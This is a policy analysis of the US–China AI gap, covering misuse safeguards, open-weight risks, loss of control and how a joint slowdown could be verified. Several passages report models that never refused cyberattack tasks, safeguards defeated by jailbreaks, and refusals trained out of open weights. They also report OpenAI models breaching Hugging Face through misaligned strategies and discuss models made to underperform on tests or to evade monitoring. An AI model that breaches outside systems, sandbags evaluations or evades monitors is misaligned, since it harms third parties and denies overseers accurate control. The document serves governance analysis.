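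GLM-5.2 refused much less often when users didn't state a harmful purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working cyberattack tools, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the safeguards of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks either.

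Chinese models are therefore easier to misuse on the whole, but how much easier depends on the company and the kind of request. For example, in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's newer V4 answered sensitive biological questions more often than GLM-5.2 did.

These tests also provide little evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses to help a terrorist may still deceive its developer. Concordia AI tracks both dangers in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. That trend covers developers in both countries.

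### Company frameworks and state rules

Chinese companies disclose less about their safety work. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found a year later that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek also did not join a second round of voluntary commitments within China.

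The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the most developed Chinese safety framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. But the laboratory doesn't make China's leading models, and the framework doesn't bind the companies that do.

Some of those companies became more careful in 2026. Concordia AI reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and that ByteDance set up a new safety department. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded companies in both countries and credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risks, but no Chinese company ranked in the top three.

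The Chinese state regulates chatbots closely, but mainly for other reasons. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments asks models to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they shouldn't answer. Content that threatens state power or socialist values comes first on its list of risks. Chinese companies can evidently train models to refuse when the government insists, so their weaker safeguards on hacking and weapons probably reflect priorities as well as skill. (CAISI's jailbreak did make its test harder than one with plain questions.)

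China addresses catastrophic AI risks mostly in guidance, chiefly the AI Safety Governance Framework written by the standards committee TC260. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the framework's second version reflects growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. That version also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the internet regulator prefers to update the framework every year and has not rushed to issue new binding rules.

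A third version followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term. Official concern is therefore growing from a low level, but there is little sign yet that it would make a Chinese company stop training a model.

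### Why a downloaded model can lose its safeguards

A closed model has safeguards both in the model itself and on the servers that run it. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and uses its servers to screen messages, monitor for suspicious use and block offending accounts.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers avoids the safeguards that developers put around hosted models. The model keeps its trained refusals, but the user can train them away by changing its parameters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says this is often easy. The developer can't withdraw the model afterwards, because copies may be on any number of private machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes that developers release a model openly only when credible evidence shows that people can control its risks.

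For open-weight models, the difference between 94% and 8% matters mainly for casual misuse, because a skilled attacker can remove a model's refusals even if its developer was careful. It matters more how capable the model is and whether its developer publishes the weights.

Closed models aren't secure either. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If every attempt is equally likely to succeed, each one has about a 7% chance, since

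1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.5.

A company can reduce an attacker's chance of success to about one in five by blocking them after three attempts, provided they can't open another account. Nobody can block a person who uses a downloaded model, so that person can keep trying.

### The defenders' window

As long as open-weight models trail closed ones, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 for this purpose. Anthropic says that Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox web browser that month than in all of 2025.

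AISI's measurements suggest that this window is getting shorter. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

A few months can make a large difference. Suppose defenders protect half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. If attackers get an equally capable model after eight months, about 6% of the originally vulnerable systems are still exposed, compared with 25% if they get it after four. The rate is invented, but a gradual decline is realistic because hospitals and small firms often install fixes late.

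Defenders lose part of the window if they can't use the closed model. The US government's June 2026 order on Mythos 5, for example, kept cyber defenders from using the model for about two weeks. A staged release, by contrast, gives defenders access before anyone else.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what attackers can do. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated network.

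| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

In a separate test of 41 real browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The network simulation had no active defenders, so the one complete attack might not work on a well-run company.

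Price also matters. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford around 70 runs with it for the price of one with Claude.

The window helps less against engineered pathogens. A software company can send out a fix overnight, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months to reach the public even in an emergency. An open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be dangerous after almost any delay measured in months, so preventing its release matters more than delaying it slightly.

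If a Chinese company reached the frontier first and published its weights, defenders would have no head start in fixing vulnerabilities, because attackers would get the model on the same day. If it kept the model private, the Chinese government might learn about new vulnerabilities before foreign defenders did. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of software and network equipment to report vulnerabilities in their products to the government within two days.

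The Chinese government could restrict open releases but so far seems content with them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. It adds that open models spread Chinese technology and may earn the country goodwill. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged a Shanghai conference to encourage open source the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and warned about AI's advance in the same speech. Concordia AI doesn't expect the export controls China proposed in October to end open-weight releases.

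### Authoritarian rule and permanent tyranny

Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI partly because AI could remove a limit on repression. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, for example, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and to China's sale of such technology to other autocracies.

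How useful AI is for repression inside China depends on how capable Chinese AI is, not on how far it trails American AI. Once Chinese models can read and judge every message in the country, the police can use them even if American models are twenty months ahead. Speeding up American AI would not prevent this, and might make it happen sooner because Chinese companies copy American models. Chip controls could delay it, since monitoring a billion people takes a lot of computing power.

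The gap matters more for people outside China. If China had the best AI, it could threaten other countries or make them depend on its systems. A tyranny that no foreign power could resist would also be much harder to end.

The political slant of Chinese models is weaker evidence for this danger than it may look. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. But it also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from Moonshot, was heavily censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. That looks more like compliance with Chinese law than an attempt to persuade foreigners. The fear of permanent tyranny is also about what a government could do with AI, which a test of a chatbot's opinions can't measure.

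China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives a better reason for concern, arguing that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and that parts of what the state means by AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". If safety includes protecting the Party from criticism, a Chinese company can follow every safety rule and still help make the regime permanent.

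AI could also concentrate power in a democracy, as Katzke and Futerman warn, because an American president or company chief with obedient AI would need fewer people who might refuse an order. That reduces the difference between the two countries without removing it. The extra risk of tyranny from a Chinese advance is roughly

increase in the chance that China dominates × (risk of tyranny if China dominates − risk if it doesn't).

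Suppose a narrower gap raises the chance of Chinese dominance by ten percentage points. If Chinese dominance has a 60% chance of leading to permanent tyranny and the alternative has a 20% chance, the total risk of tyranny rises by four points. If the alternative's chance is 50%, perhaps because it would mean unchecked American dominance, the risk rises by only one point. Nobody can measure these chances. The alternative also includes a world in which neither country dominates, and a narrower gap could make that more likely.

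### Loss of control and the leader's own record

An AI that escaped control in either China or the United States would endanger both countries equally. A country's political values affect this risk only by influencing how carefully its developers work.

OpenAI, a developer in the country that leads in AI, has had a serious incident. On July 21, 2026, it said that its unreleased models had caused a security breach that Hugging Face had reported the week before (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' cyber abilities at the time. It first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An internal research model was mainly responsible, and OpenAI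 calls the breach the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models.

Stricter rules for public releases would not have prevented the breach, because the public had no access to the models. For the same reason, a Chinese company could have matched every American safeguard against misuse and still been at risk of such an accident. The risk is probably greatest in the country with the most capable models, which for now is the United States.

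OpenAI did investigate the incident and publish its findings. Chinese companies disclose so little about their testing that a lack of similar reports from them would mean little. But American safeguards also depend heavily on what each company decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

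Chinese developers may also be taking less of this risk now. In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, describes them as less interested than American developers in AI that improves itself and more interested in practical products. That could change if they had more chips.

A narrower gap could still raise the total risk by bringing a second country to dangerous capabilities before anyone has learned to handle them. Suppose an American company runs a 10% risk of losing control when it crosses the safety threshold. A Chinese company that crosses it soon afterwards, with weaker precautions, runs a 15% risk. The chance that at least one of them loses control is

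1 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 23.5%.

If the Chinese company catches up a year later and better methods have reduced its risk to 5%, the total risk is 14.5%. The delay helps only if those methods reach China and its companies use them. American secrecy about safety research could therefore cancel much of the benefit of a longer lead.

### Which catastrophes a narrower gap makes more likely

China can catch up because its own companies speed up or because American companies slow down, and the effects differ.

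| Catastrophe | Chinese companies speed up | American companies slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty misuse | More likely if they publish the weights; otherwise little change | Dangerous open models arrive no sooner, but defenders get less warning |
| Loss of control | Somewhat more likely | Less likely if the Americans use the time for safety work |
| Great-power war | Less likely up to parity, more likely if China seems about to overtake | The same |
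| Permanent tyranny | Repression in China comes sooner, and Chinese dominance is more likely | Chinese dominance is more likely, but repression in China comes no sooner |

The evidence of danger is strongest for misuse. AISI has measured the shrinking lag in cyber skills, and nobody disputes that users can remove an open model's safeguards. But this danger comes from publishing the weights, so China could reduce it by keeping its most dangerous models closed, even if the gap kept narrowing. An American company that published equally capable weights would create the same danger.

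For loss of control, the difference in safety practice is a reason to prefer that China arrive later, but not a reason for the United States to hurry. Hurrying would bring forward the 10% risk from the American company in the example, and perhaps increase it, without making the Chinese company more careful.

The entry on war follows from the problem of shifting power. As China catches up, it has less reason to fear American dominance and so less reason to attack. But if China seemed about to overtake the United States, American leaders would fear that waiting would leave them at China's mercy, which would give them more reason to attack. The risk of war is therefore lower when both sides expect a narrow gap to last than when the gap is closing fast.

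## Whether the two countries can agree to slow down and check each other

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to give up its position relative to the other, and the size of the gap would matter much less. If both drop to half speed, a leader that is eight months ahead stays ahead for as long as the arrangement lasts, and the follower needs 16 months to make the progress it used to make in eight. But each country has to be able to tell whether the other has slowed down.

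### What an agreement could limit

| Limit on | How a rival could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Count chips, measure power use, inspect data centres | Better algorithms get more out of the same chips |
| AI doing AI research | Place evaluators inside companies | The evidence is full of trade secrets |
| Measured capability | Run common tests on every new model | A developer can make a model score worse than it could |
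| Release | Watch which models reach the public | Development continues inside the companies |

Compute is an obvious thing to limit because inspectors can count chips, but it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish warned that a rule covering only training runs above that size would miss capable models. Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10^25 operations.

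That number would soon be out of date too. The lower of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's two estimates is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations next year would achieve what takes 1.6 × 10^26 today. A treaty would have to lower its threshold regularly or cap each country's total stock of chips.

A limit on automated research would address the danger more directly, but checking compliance would require access to the companies' internal information. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its compute. Outside evaluators from METR then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration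 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways. With an assessment like this, Beijing would have to trust an American organisation's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence behind them.

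### Checking chips without seeing the models

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to check training runs that would keep most secrets safe:

1. From time to time, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model it is training. This is a short code that depends on the model's parameters, but nobody can work out the parameters from it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of how it trained each model.
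3. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer shows which recorded training run each fingerprint came from.
4. Computers at a site that both sides trust repeat short stretches of that run, to confirm that the record is true. Only the verdict leaves the site.

The inspectors need surprisingly few chips. Suppose a country secretly uses 1% of its known chips for a forbidden run. The chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

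1 − 0.99^n,

which is about 95% for 300 chips, whether the country has a hundred thousand or ten million. But the method covers only chips that the inspectors know about and that can save fingerprints. It was also designed for training, whereas automated research would use many chips to run finished models.

Rival countries have accepted inspectors before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. They checked what came out but did not enter the workshops. AI research is harder to check this way because a lab can send a finished model out over a network.

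### From company promises to a deal with China

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
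3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for the evaluators, since supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to take in such evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and they could develop methods that a treaty would later need. The American lead limits how much the United States can slow down, and an agreement with China would remove that limit.

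Anthropic has since gone further. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what qualifies, and a treaty with the same exemption would have the same problem.

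Many people in the industry say they would accept a joint slowdown. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, signed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials.

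The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but not for a pause. They gave up little by signing, and the statement is not evidence of what Chinese developers would accept.

### A limit based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a common yardstick in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its log-perplexity (also called pretraining loss) is

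the average of −ln(probability it gave to the token that really came next).

A lower number means better predictions. Small changes in the number have accompanied large changes in what OpenAI's models can do. The middle column below assumes that Pachocki used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
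| 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solve major open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects transformative new abilities in the last range but can't say which ones. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Ordinary tests go out of date as models master them, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years.

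OpenAI adopted the idea as policy on November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, although this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other companies were working to comparable standards. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) pointed out that Pachocki's essay did not specify what developers must achieve before crossing the first limit or who would check.

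Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on December 4 and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. It misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's numbers for three OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

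| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 12 points is about ten months of progress. The two countries are eight or nine months apart, so a measure that can be wrong by ten months is a weak basis for a deal between them.

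Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that perplexity gets worse but the model doesn't. Under a limit, companies would want their models to look worse than they are, which is the reverse of the usual problem with benchmarks. If the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models the wrong aims. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

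Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, and that developers use different data and so can't easily compare their figures. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, so the two companies mainly disagree about how much to rely on it. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers could train a model to do badly on some of those tests too, though probably not as easily. If a limit also covered Chinese companies, inspectors would need a common set of texts that no developer had trained on, and access to the models before any company began to use them.

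### What the governments have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to talk. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both agreements. The fact sheet also mentions Trump's call for arms control talks with Russia and China, but that item doesn't refer to AI, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

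A hotline wouldn't slow AI down, but it could prevent a war that neither side wants. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's systems by itself, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. But a hotline works only if someone answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

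Neither president has offered to slow down. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi said AI must remain "always under human control". Beijing had accused Amodei, who wants tighter curbs on Chinese AI, of following a "Cold War playbook".

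Days after the summit, on September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards.
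- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, it sets no limit on the speed of AI development, and no Chinese company signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, outside auditors in every leading American company would make it easier to verify a later agreement, and the signatories accept that turning the controls into law may make sense.

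### How the gap affects the bargain

A country that is behind may refuse an agreement that would keep it behind, and the leader may refuse to give up an advantage it expects to grow. Both reactions depend less on the current gap than on how each country expects the gap to change.

Suppose each month of the American lead in AI is worth one point to the United States and takes one point from China. The lead is eight months, and both governments expect it to grow to 12 without an agreement. Compared with that outcome, freezing the lead at eight months would leave the United States four points worse off and China four points better off. If the agreement also lowers the risk of losing control of AI, and that is worth three points to each country, the United States ends up one point worse off overall and China seven points better off. China could win American consent with a concession worth two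 points, perhaps on rare earths.

Now suppose the United States expects its lead to grow to 12 months while China expects it to shrink to four. Each country expects to lose four points from a freeze and gain three, so neither wants one. No concession can help, because whatever one side gained the other would lose. Disagreement about the trend can be a bigger obstacle to a deal than a wide gap, and trusted measurements of both countries' progress could make a deal easier. By the same reasoning, the Americans Qian met, who fear that hidden advantages will soon speed up China's progress, ought to find a reliable freeze attractive.

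Nuclear arms control is some evidence that rivals agree to limits more readily when they are about equal. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number of long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer, refused, much as it had rejected the Baruch Plan. It agreed to talks in 1969, when it had about as many land-based missiles as the United States, and in 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of missile launchers, which they could verify by satellite. But the freeze did not cover warheads, and both countries went on to put several on each missile. A limit on AI chips might fail in a similar way if it did not cover better algorithms.

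The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how a clear lead can help countries agree to limits. The United States could afford to build far more battleships than Japan. It offered to scrap 30 of its own, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan also accepted limits. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%, partly because an unlimited race would have left it further behind. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, when Japan, by then more ambitious and less willing to accept a smaller navy, withdrew.

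China is more like Japan in 1921 if it expects America's advantage in chips to keep it behind, and more like the Soviet Union in 1964 if it expects to catch up using its own chips. The naval case also shows that a follower wants something in return for accepting second place. Amodei wants to hold firm on export controls while negotiating, which rules out selling China more chips, probably the most valuable concession the United States could make. But those sales would also make a breach of the agreement more dangerous, unless inspectors could monitor the chips.

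The two countries could also agree on a common ceiling on capability. The United States would reach it first and stop, and China would catch up. The United States would have to accept losing its lead in models, but it would keep its much larger supply of chips. China would therefore have to accept that the United States could pull ahead quickly if the agreement collapsed.

A lead makes it easier for the leader to trust an agreement. If American companies slow to half speed while Chinese companies secretly continue at full speed, an eight-month American lead lasts 16 months, which gives inspectors plenty of time to detect the cheating. Countries that are equally advanced have no such margin. But a lead doesn't protect the follower if the leader cheats, and it makes inspections riskier for the leader, because its laboratories have more worth copying.

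### Whether cheating would stay hidden

The strongest objection to a joint slowdown is that a country could break it in secret. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a forbidden training run looks much like permitted work from outside. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't even confirm Anthropic's six-week delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The Soviet Union hid a large breach of the biological weapons treaty for years, and that treaty provided for no routine inspections. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a company's progress stays hidden, the harder it is to sustain a slowdown.

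The best reason to think the two countries could check each other is that AI software needs hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 of these chips busy for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. Inspectors could look for the heat and power lines. They could also look for missing chip deliveries, because a few companies make nearly all the world's advanced chips. Embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers would make a secret run more likely to be discovered.

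A training run of 10^25 operations needs only about 2,900 chips and four megawatts of power, which a country could hide in an ordinary industrial building. But one training run is not enough to overtake a rival. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other work rather than the final training of the models it released. A secret programme that kept up with the frontier would need many more chips than its largest run used, and all its staff would have to keep quiet.

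This reply holds as long as people and large numbers of chips set the pace of research. If a hidden site could run AI researchers that worked ten times as fast, it would take less than four weeks to catch up with a rival that was eight months ahead and working at half speed. Inspectors who came every few months would arrive too late. An agreement would therefore be much easier to verify if the two countries reached it before AI could do AI research without human help.
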